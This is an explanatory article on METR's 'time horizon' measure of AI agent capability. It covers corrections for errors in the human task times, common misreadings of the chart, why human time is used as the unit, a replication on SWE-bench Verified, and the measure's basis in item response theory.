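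Random errors in recorded task times bias the time horizon. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too high, just as the highest scorers on an exam are more likely to have had a lucky day. If several "20-hour" tasks really take 10 hours, an agent that completes them will get too long a time horizon. Errors also mix tasks of different true lengths, which flattens the curve and makes 80 percent time horizons too short.

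As a check, Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long. This lowered the 50 percent time horizons of recent agents by 10 to 15 percent, and some were still above eight hours. Overestimated lengths for the longest tasks therefore cannot be the main reason for these agents' long time horizons.

Barry used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to estimate what the time horizon would be if the human times had no error. Barry added different amounts of random error to the human times, created 200 altered data sets for each amount, and measured how much the time horizon grew. Extending this trend backwards gives the estimate for zero error. This correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and increased its 80 percent time horizon by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. For agents before Opus 4.5, it made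 little difference to the 50 percent time horizon.

The next table shows Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon with four of the curves. All the pre-correction figures except the first are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Curve | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min |
| Logistic, with success never above 99.5% | about 11 hours | 7 h 4 min |
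| Logistic, with one slope for all agents | about 8.5 hours | 7 h 51 min |
| Weibull | about 11 hours | 6 h 49 min |

After the correction the four curves agree much more closely, so much of the earlier difference between them may have come from errors in the human times. The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the time horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150 percent. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

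Applying the correction and using only the private tasks gives a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for METR's curve. This is less than half the published figure, but just inside its confidence interval, which starts at 5.3 hours.

An error that scales all the human times equally has a more predictable effect. The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so doubling every human time would double every time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) considered an error as large as the typical difference between one baseliner and another. If all the human times were wrong by that much in the same direction, time horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. Random uncertainty in the human times matters much less, and including it widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent.

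ErnestScribbler also accounted for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raised agents' time horizons by between 28 and 47 percent. An increase is expected, because a person who gives up on a task after six hours would probably need more than six hours to finish it, so counting failed attempts raises the estimated length of hard tasks. The size of the increase should depend on why people gave up. If many of them stopped because another task paid better, as Kwa and colleagues believed, a correction that treats every failure as a sign of difficulty overestimates how long the tasks take.

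Barry's correction for random error and ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts are of similar size and point in opposite directions. Applying only one would mislead readers about whether the published time horizons are too long or too short.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical baseliner's, and the time horizons of the strongest agents would be too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

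## What a stated horizon does and does not tell you

People often take "this agent has a two-hour time horizon" to mean something METR did not measure. *MIT Technology Review* has called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Sydney Von Arx of METR told the same magazine that "people are reading too much into the graph", according to Thompson's article *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026). Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 the magazine again described frequent misinterpretations and blamed the complexity of the measure. METR answers the most common questions on its time-horizon page, and Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR describes further misreadings.

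### How long the agent works

The two hours in the time horizon are a person's working time, and the agent's running time is not used in the calculation. The *New York Times* reporter made the horizon sound like a measure of stamina by writing that people really wanted to know how long agents could work before getting stuck.

Agents are usually several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer steps, according to METR. An agent can often write a program in one go, where a person would write a little, test it and revise. The agent also has to look up fewer things, and many agents write code faster. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary widely with the agent's set-up and the company that runs the model.

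An agent four times as fast as a person would take half an hour to finish a task that takes the person two hours. Running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour time horizon, because it may have spent the night failing at a task that a person could finish in one hour.

### Tasks longer and shorter than two hours

Even careful organisations sometimes describe the time horizon as a maximum. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page, which republishes METR's figures, describes each model's figure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", although the methodology further down gives the correct 50 percent definition.

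An agent's longest successful task can be much longer than its time horizon. Suppose an agent has a two-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, as in the earlier worked example. Its predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is 23 percent, so it should complete four or five out of twenty. Its longest success would then be at least four times its time horizon. This maximum would also tend to grow whenever METR added more long tasks or allowed more attempts, even if the agent stayed the same.

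A two-hour time horizon also does not mean that the agent can do every shorter task. The *New York Times* article describes the chart as showing the length of task an agent can complete "reliably", and the headline of Faisal's article, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", omits the success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. GPT-5 should therefore fail one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes, which is less than a fifth of its 50 percent time horizon. The curve through those two points predicts 66 percent success on one-hour tasks and 89 percent on ten-minute ones.

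### Half of the tasks, or even odds on each

An agent with a 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks might have even odds on every task, or it might always complete half of the tasks and never complete the other half. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as an average over all tasks of a given length, so both kinds of agent have the same average.

Real agents are somewhere in between. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

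This affects whether a failed task is worth retrying. The table shows the share of tasks on which an agent would succeed at least once. The figures for GPT-5's mix are based on an assumed 50% chance of success on each task in the mixed third.

| | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every task | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5's mix | 50% | 63% | 67% |

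More attempts help GPT-5 a little, but most of the benefit comes from the first few. Someone who has learned which tasks the agent handles well can get a success rate much higher than 50 percent by giving it those tasks.

"Never" here means not once in METR's handful of runs. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of completing a task will still fail six runs in a row about half the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to complete some of the tasks in the "never" third occasionally.

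### Whose two hours

METR's reference person is skilled but new to the project. METR looks for people who might naturally do the task in their jobs. David Rein, a METR researcher, told AXRP that timing random people would not produce a useful measure, because they do not do such work.

A programmer who has maintained some software for years might fix a bug in 20 minutes that would take a new hire two hours. METR would call this a two-hour task, so it thinks its human times are probably longer than experts would need for equivalent work in their own jobs. An agent with a two-hour time horizon may only be able to handle work that takes an experienced employee much less than two hours.

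Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than METR's baseliners. Kwa estimates that different ways of measuring human times, including whom to time and how to average the results, could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

The human baseline differs between studies. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the idea to another set of tasks, uses a language model to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need without AI assistance. METR timed real people, and on RE-Bench it let them use AI tools. Such tools make people faster, which shortens the human times and therefore the agents' time horizons. As a result, a two-hour horizon on one suite may not be equivalent to a two-hour horizon on the other.

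### One piece of work, in one field

METR does not count searching for a few facts in a text of 10 million words as a long task. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours to read it all, but many people could each search a part. Similarly, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that time horizons differ enormously between tasks. One of its examples is that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take people days to read. But by METR's definition, this ability does not give a system a time horizon of days, because the reading splits easily into independent parts.

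METR agrees with the essay's broader point and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Kwa reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, which would reduce a two-hour horizon to between one and three minutes. A stated time horizon should therefore always come with the field it refers to.

Even within software, length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range of the original suite, most of which came from hacking contests. It suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about teaching the model to hack. If so, the failures reveal little about how the model would do on other three-hour programming jobs.

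Kwa gives another example from SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs with real prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes. Kwa does not know why. Kwa also notes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, and that this could bias the results.

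Very long time horizons are even harder to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but when Kwa wrote the note, every task in METR's suite was self-contained and none involved a conversation with a person. A three-year time horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do a whole three-year project alone. Kwa thinks the existing tasks don't determine which interpretation is right.

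### Deciding what to delegate

Kwa says explicitly that a two-hour time horizon does not justify handing over every task that takes less than two hours. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

A 50 percent success rate can be useful when people check an agent's results, as many users do. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, warned that a business would not last long if it handed its operations to an AI that completes a task only half the time. That is a good argument against running a company without human supervision.

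Whether an agent saves time depends partly on how long its work takes to check, which the time horizon doesn't measure. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. If the person spends 15 minutes checking the agent's work and redoes the whole task when the agent has failed, they spend an average of 15 + 60 = 75 minutes, which saves 45 minutes. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 150 minutes, which is 30 minutes longer than doing the task without the agent. In this simple case, which ignores the time for writing instructions, delegating saves time only if checking takes less than half as long as doing the task.

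For similar reasons, doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the amount of work it automates. Kwa expects that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Measuring how much an agent speeds up research would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves, which Kwa suggests getting from screen recordings or the logs of programming tools.

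### Jobs

The chart does not measure AI's ability to take over all human jobs, and Thompson puts the belief that it does first on a list of myths. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour time horizon is not equivalent to a full working day. Employees know things that new hires do not, most jobs are outside the fields that METR tests, and most involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. The difference shows up in tests on a company's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

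Employment figures also suggest that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean automating every eight-hour job. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was well above eight hours. That month, Coast FM reported that employment statistics in Britain and the United States showed little sign of any effect from AI, and that job advertisements for software engineers on Indeed were rising. Large effects could still come later. Joel Becker of METR pointed out in the same report that such statistics lag the economy by some months, and that much of the progress was very recent.

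### How precise the figure is

The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is about 11 times the lower, a difference equal to about two years of progress if time horizons double every seven months. Kwa stresses that METR takes these limits seriously and has no idea whether the model's true time horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

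Small differences between models' time horizons mean little. When METR published GPT-5's result in August 2025, it listed 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which makes Grok 4 look about 20 percent better. But Kwa and colleagues' paper gives o3 about 110 minutes, the same as Grok 4's figure, so the two published estimates for o3 differ by as much as the apparent gap between the models.

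Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual figures, but Kwa sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best. If time horizons double every seven months, a 20 percent lead equals less than two months of progress. However, The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, and Coast FM reports that markets move on small changes in assessments of AI.

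Leaving out the interval is a bigger mistake than quoting a slightly outdated figure. In mid-March 2026, Thompson repeated METR's original figure of more than 14 hours for Opus 4.6, two weeks after METR had corrected it. The correction was tiny compared with the interval, which was about 60 hours wide. Becker told Sky News that METR's staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing.

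The chart is much better at showing progress over several years. The time horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, an increase of about 8,700 times, or 13 doublings. An error of a factor of two in either figure would change the number of doublings by only one. Kwa considers the long-run rate of growth one of the paper's most important results, and it was robust in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, where the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

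Changes in the rate of growth are less certain. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. If METR consistently estimated their lengths too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Why there is no 99 percent time horizon

METR does not have enough tasks to check an estimate of an agent's time horizon at 99 percent success, which anyone who needs a dependable agent would like to know. Such an estimate can be read off the fitted curve, but it depends almost entirely on the curve's assumed shape. For GPT-5, extending the curve through its 50 and 80 percent time horizons gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute.

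Failures are so rare at a 99 percent success rate that measuring them takes a great many tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 97 percent still has about a 40 percent chance of passing all of 30 different tasks, so a perfect score on 30 tasks would be poor evidence for 99 percent. Its chance of passing all of 300 tasks is about one in 10,000. Kwa estimates that METR would need around 300 tasks in each band of task lengths, while Time Horizon 1.1 has only 228 tasks in total. The tasks would also have to be very varied, or they might not include the kind on which the agent fails in practice.

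Measuring a 99 percent time horizon would also require tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2 percent of the tasks at every length were impossible or had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98 percent, and METR would estimate every model's 99 percent time horizon as zero. The same faults would make little difference to the 50 percent time horizon.

METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them. It expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. That similarity is fairly weak evidence, since the two figures are not independent.

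### Readings that underestimate agents

Many misreadings of a time horizon overstate what agents can do, but some understate it. People underestimate an agent if they take a two-hour time horizon as the longest it can work or the longest task it can complete, or if they hear "50 percent" and assume it fails half of all tasks. The 50 percent applies only to tasks as long as the time horizon, where it is not obviously a poor result. METR's baseliners failed about half of their attempts on the original suite's longer tasks, though not always because the tasks were too hard.

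A time horizon also does not limit the total work that agents can do. An agent with a one-hour time horizon should solve about 500 of 1,000 separate one-hour problems. That is about 500 hours of human work, and many copies of the agent could do it at the same time.

The chart can also lag behind the best models. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and it skips some. It warns readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

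Uncertainty about a single model can also lead people to doubt the whole trend. Sky News concluded from the wide interval for Opus 4.6 that AI progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down", even though Becker told its reporter that progress was accelerating. The shorter doubling time that Faisal reported in November supports Becker's claim.

Even specialists have underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median forecast at 24 hours in case growth had sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Faisal reports a time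 horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 40 hours, at the upper end of Cotra's range, although METR had changed its task suite in the meantime.

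## The case for human time as the unit of capability

METR developed time horizons because it needed a quantity for the vertical axis of a chart of AI progress. David Rein told AXRP that the quantity had to apply to models released many years apart, and that people had to be able to relate it directly to real-world work. Human time covers the range from GPT-2 to current agents, and readers can picture a two-hour programming job without knowing the test it comes from. Cotra considers it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

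### Compared with a percentage score

A percentage depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. Kwa and colleagues give each model's average success rate separately for the three parts of the original suite:

| Model | SWAA (seconds) | HCAST (minutes to hours) | RE-Bench (8 hours) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 97% | 30% | 2% | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 99% | 46% | 11% | 29 minutes |
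| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% | 39 minutes |

The three models look equally good on SWAA alone and almost equally bad on RE-Bench alone. When the time horizon is calculated from all three parts, o1's is four times as long as GPT-4's.

The mix of tasks still matters, because a few tasks can change a time horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025, and objects to drawing conclusions about the future of AI from so few. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a time horizon of more than an hour, but METR estimated 59 minutes because the model failed every task in the next range up. Time horizons also have no upper limit, unlike percentage scores, but they are still hard to measure once a suite runs out of long tasks, as METR found with Claude Mythos Preview.

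Human time can put different benchmarks on the same scale, even though a score on one cannot be converted into a score on another. Rein points out that typical language benchmarks of the 2010s consist of questions that take people a few seconds, while many current agent benchmarks contain tasks that take hours. The comparison only works if the people being timed are similarly familiar with the work. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers did, so a "one-hour task" is very different depending on which group was timed.

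Measuring tasks in human time also gives a rough idea of what they are worth, which percentages don't, because hours can be multiplied by a wage. Kwa and colleagues use $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at grade L4, which makes a two-hour task worth about $290 in labour. More than 80 percent of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of the engineer's pay for the same task. But this is the cost of having a person do the task, and the result may be worth much more or much less to whoever wants it.

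The last complaint about benchmarks is that their makers often pick tasks because current models fail them. Measuring tasks in human time does not solve this problem. If METR collected only two-hour tasks that current agents fail, the tasks would still take humans two hours, but the agents' time horizons would come out too short. To reduce this bias, METR wrote the SWAA tasks without looking at models' results and designed most HCAST tasks to be realistic jobs for someone with a few years' experience, rather than as hard as possible. Some selection remains, because METR still favours tasks slightly beyond current models.

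### Why length and not difficulty

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested rating tasks in other ways, such as by having people score their difficulty from 1 to 10, or by the years of education they require or the share of people who succeed at them. Rein replied that these would mostly measure expertise, which other benchmarks already cover. Models had nearly saturated one he had worked on, GPQA, a set of science questions at roughly PhD level. They could also solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few people can do. But at the time of the interview, in September 2025, he thought they often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight, and he wanted a measure that would show this weakness.

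METR therefore tries to exclude expertise from the measure by timing people who already have it. Rein hopes this brings the measure closer to the number of actions a task requires, and so to "agency more broadly", but he calls this an open area and does not want to overclaim.

Filan worried that METR's scale gives similar ratings to tasks of very different difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes for someone who can do it. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, although far fewer people do. The scale would rate the two tasks as equally long. Rein saw this as largely intentional, since the difference is mostly a matter of what people have learned.

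Rein objected to using people's success rates because a failure may only mean that METR chose someone who had never used a particular tool. Filan pointed out that times also depend on who is chosen, and Rein was not sure that they depend on it as much.

Rein argues against using price instead of time as the measure, although price reflects both time and expertise. In the 1940s, people worked as human "computers", and paying them to multiply ten-digit numbers was expensive. Judging by price, one would have expected machines to take a long time to manage this, but they soon did it very well. Rein thinks today's models are likewise much better than one would expect at tasks that require years of study.

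The example is also a problem for human time, because multiplying ten-digit numbers by hand is slow as well as expensive. The time a task takes a person can predict a machine's success only on kinds of work that are laborious for both. Researchers have to check whether this holds for each kind of work, and check again as the machines change.

METR's researchers have tried counting actions instead of human time, but found it hard to learn much from the results. Rein does not claim that they have tried every alternative. They have also rated tasks for "messiness", or features of real work such as unclear goals, and these ratings help predict whether agents succeed. But people disagree about what is messy, and one of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them all. Rein's best guess is that METR will keep using human time, adjusted for other properties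 of the tasks, if human time can still be measured.

### What has to be true

The case for human time depends on four assumptions:

- METR can measure human time consistently, so that an hour means the same for one task as for another.
- Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.
- Each task is one coherent piece of work and not a collection of shorter ones.
- Success on the suite says something about work outside it.

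The first assumption is weakest for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the time a ten-minute task takes may therefore have little to do with how hard the work is.

Very long tasks may not be single, coherent tasks. Cotra observes that a month-long software project is much easier to divide among several people than an hour of debugging, and that teams should nearly always divide projects that take years of work. She suspects that many projects that take several months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

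If every large project could be divided cleanly into shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and the length of the whole project would then be a poor measure of how hard it was for agents. One of her colleagues has proposed using the time a large team would need instead.

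METR never intended its tasks to represent all jobs. Rein says it concentrated on software partly because it worries most about AI speeding up AI research, and partly because programs can easily check the answers. He accepts that the suite may overstate what models can do in other fields, because AI developers also put much of their effort into software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving, though the data for these are often less robust.

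### How closely success follows human time

The evidence for the second assumption is fairly strong. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across all the models they tested and compared it with the logarithm of human time. A straight line explained about 80 percent of the variation between tasks (an R² of about 0.8). The line appears to fall by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time, from nearly 100 percent on two-second tasks to about 4 percent on eight-hour tasks.

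Some of this close fit comes from the range of task lengths. The longest tasks take people more than 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any measure that separated trivial questions from day-long projects would predict success well over that range. The fit is weaker evidence that a 20-minute task is harder than a 10-minute one, and Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty only weakly between 2 and 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also saw success rates drop suddenly between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. The two sets differ in more than length, since SWAA tasks have a single step and many are multiple-choice.

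Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' results. This supports putting all agents on a single scale, but it does not show that human time is the right one, since anything else that makes a task hard for every model would also produce a high correlation. Filan noticed that results correlate much more strongly among models from GPT-4 onwards than among earlier models. Rein did not know why, but thought that differences in how METR ran the older models might be part of the reason.

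### The same method on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark whose tasks METR had not written. The tasks are real problems from large open-source projects such as Django. Annotators had estimated how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and had sorted them into four groups, from less than 15 minutes to more than four hours.

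Time horizons on this benchmark also grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but they doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own suite, the doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days. The six models with results on both show where the difference comes from:

| Model | Time horizon, METR's suite | Time horizon, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
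| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older version | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The two figures are fairly close for o1, but they differ by a factor of more than seven for the two weakest models. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' times are too short for the easiest problems. Their baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems from the shortest group. The geometric mean of those times is 33 minutes, but the calculation had assumed about 4. Two problems from the one-to-four-hour group took between two and three hours each, close to the assumed two hours. A baseliner must first learn the code, which adds proportionally much more time to a short job than to a long one.

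These errors exaggerate the differences in length between problems. The annotators estimated that the one-to-four-hour problems take about 30 times as long as the shortest ones, or five doublings. The baseliners took only four times as long, or two doublings. An agent that progresses from the easier group to the harder one therefore appears to make two and a half times as many doublings on the annotators' scale as on the baseliners'. This difference is enough to explain the shorter doubling time, although the evidence comes from only six problems. The replication is good evidence that growth on real software problems was exponential, but weak evidence of how fast it was.

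### Why METR trusts the growth rate more

METR is more confident about how fast time horizons grow than about any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard task suite shifts all the models' horizons together and so affects the growth rate less. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Both ends are within 20 percent of the estimate, a much narrower range than for a single model's time horizon.

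The growth rate matters more for forecasts than the starting time horizon does. The paper estimates when a model will reach a time horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, starting from o1's 39 minutes. That requires eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true time horizon were only half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

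The trend also extended to older models. Rein recalls that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's models. METR later used the SWAA tasks to extend it back to GPT-2. The doubling time was 172 days for models from 2023 onwards without SWAA and 207 days for the full suite over all six years, a difference within the margin of error. Rein had been very sceptical that progress would follow a steady trend over time, because he expected it to depend on unpredictable decisions by individual companies.

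An error in the human times leaves the growth rate unchanged only if it changes the times for short and long tasks by the same factor. The errors in the SWE-bench Verified times did not meet this condition, and those in METR's own times might not either. Kwa and colleagues say they may be underestimating the pace of improvement because leaving out failed human attempts mainly affects the longer tasks. ErnestScribbler warns that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger baseliners.

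### What it costs to time people

An ordinary benchmark needs tasks and a way to score them, but measuring a time horizon also requires timing skilled people on the tasks. Rein told AXRP that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly a few hundred thousand. Creating the tasks cost even more.

Timing people costs more as tasks get longer. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an engineer, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost about $23,000, and if half of them failed, METR would have only two usable times. Four attempts at a month-long task would cost about $96,000. Longer tasks also tend to need more specialised people, and a program often can't judge whether the result is good, so a person has to grade it.

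Rein thought that whether METR would still be using time horizons in a year or two depended largely on whether it could afford to measure them. He mentioned taking tasks from work people had already done, and having people or language models review the results. In March 2026 Cotra thought her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year. METR did add much longer tasks in November, but relied mostly on estimated human times. Estimates are far cheaper than paying engineers for weeks of work, but they can be badly wrong. The four short SWE-bench Verified problems took METR's baseliners about eight times as long as the annotators' estimates implied.

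## The view from test theory: an ability score expressed in minutes

Examiners often need to compare students who answered different questions, and percentages are a poor guide because they depend on how hard the questions were. Many large testing programmes build and score their tests with item response theory, according to Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (2020). The theory uses right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. METR adapted its time horizon formula from this theory, with agents in place of students and tasks in place of questions, so a time horizon can be read as an ability score expressed in minutes or hours.

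### Ability and difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each agent an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b. The difference between them sets the agent's chance of success:

p = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. If an agent's ability equals the task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. One more point of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and one point less lowers it to 27 percent.

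Suppose agent A has an ability of 1 and agent B an ability of 2, and both attempt three tasks:

| | Task 1 (difficulty 0) | Task 2 (difficulty 1) | Task 3 (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (ability 1) | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Agent B (ability 2) | 88% | 73% | 27% |

The gap between the agents is 15 percentage points on two of the tasks and 23 on the other. But B's odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) are 2.7 times A's on every task. The comparison therefore does not depend on which tasks the examiner picks, which is what Rasch wanted from a measurement.

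Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so a statistician infers them from the results. The natural logarithms of the odds in the table are 1, 0 and −2 for agent A, and 2, 1 and −1 for agent B. B is therefore one point more able than A, task 2 is one point harder than task 1, and task 3 is two points harder than task 2.

We can estimate only these differences from the results. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 2 means nothing by itself.

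Under the Rasch model, if all agents attempt the same tasks equally often, an agent's estimated ability depends only on how many attempts it passes, which matters for METR's figures. In the example, an agent that attempts each task once and passes tasks 1 and 2 gets an ability of about 2.2, as does one that passes tasks 1 and 3.

### Adding a slope

The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally well. A badly worded exam question may not, because it catches out good students almost as often as poor ones. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each task its own slope, a:

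p = σ(a(θ − b))

If task 3 had a slope of 2 instead of 1, A's chance of passing it would fall from 12 to 2 percent and B's from 27 to 12 percent. B would then be more than six times as likely as A to pass, instead of about twice as likely. With a slope of zero, every agent would have a 50 percent chance of passing, so the result would give no information about ability. In this model, which tasks an agent passes does matter, because a pass on a task with a steeper slope counts for more.

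A three-parameter version adds the chance of guessing correctly. METR's formula omits this, although some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions where a random guess has a 25 percent chance of being right. According to Kwa and colleagues, this affects only the time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### What METR changed

METR's formula, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), has the same form as the two-parameter model. The logarithm of the time horizon, log h, takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of human time, log t, takes the place of difficulty.

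| | Two-parameter model | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Estimated, with no natural unit | Estimated as log h, which converts to minutes |
| Difficulty | Estimated from all agents' results | Supplied in advance as log t |
| Slope | One for each task | One for each agent |

Suppose the three tasks in the example take people 10, 20 and 80 minutes. Each doubling of human time then adds one point of difficulty. Agent A's ability of 1 equals the difficulty of a 20-minute task, and agent B's ability of 2 equals that of a 40-minute task. Their time horizons are therefore 20 and 40 minutes, which are easier to understand than abilities of 1 and 2.

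In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues describe two advantages of these changes. In ordinary item response theory, the task difficulties depend on every agent's results, so adding a new model can change the scores of old ones. METR calculates each agent's time horizon separately, so a new model doesn't change the time horizons of older ones. METR also gets a time directly, without converting an ability score.

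The drawback is that METR's formula treats two tasks of the same length as equally hard, even if agents nearly always pass one and fail the other. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the note in which Alexander Barry tested other curves, calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

Giving a slope to each agent instead of each task greatly reduces the number of quantities to estimate. The original study had 16 models and 170 tasks, so METR's formula needed 32 numbers, while the two-parameter model would have needed more than 350. Only 16 models also provide little data for estimating each task's slope. But without task slopes, a task with erratic results counts as much as one that cleanly separates strong agents from weak ones.

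Because each agent has its own slope, two agents' success curves can also cross, so that one has the longer 50 percent time horizon and the other has the longer 80 percent time horizon. The variable slope is also why Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell when Barry changed its failures on short tasks to passes, which made its fitted curve steeper. If the slope were fixed, as in the Rasch model, an extra pass could only lengthen a time horizon.

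Kwa and colleagues also gave up some tools for designing tests, including Fisher information, which measures how much the result on a task is likely to improve the estimate of an agent's ability. In the Rasch model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing, so a task with a 50 percent chance is about 13 times as informative as one with a 98 percent chance. Kwa and colleagues suggest that later methods might choose tasks this way, which could make an evaluation much shorter for the same precision.

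### The Lexile scale for reading

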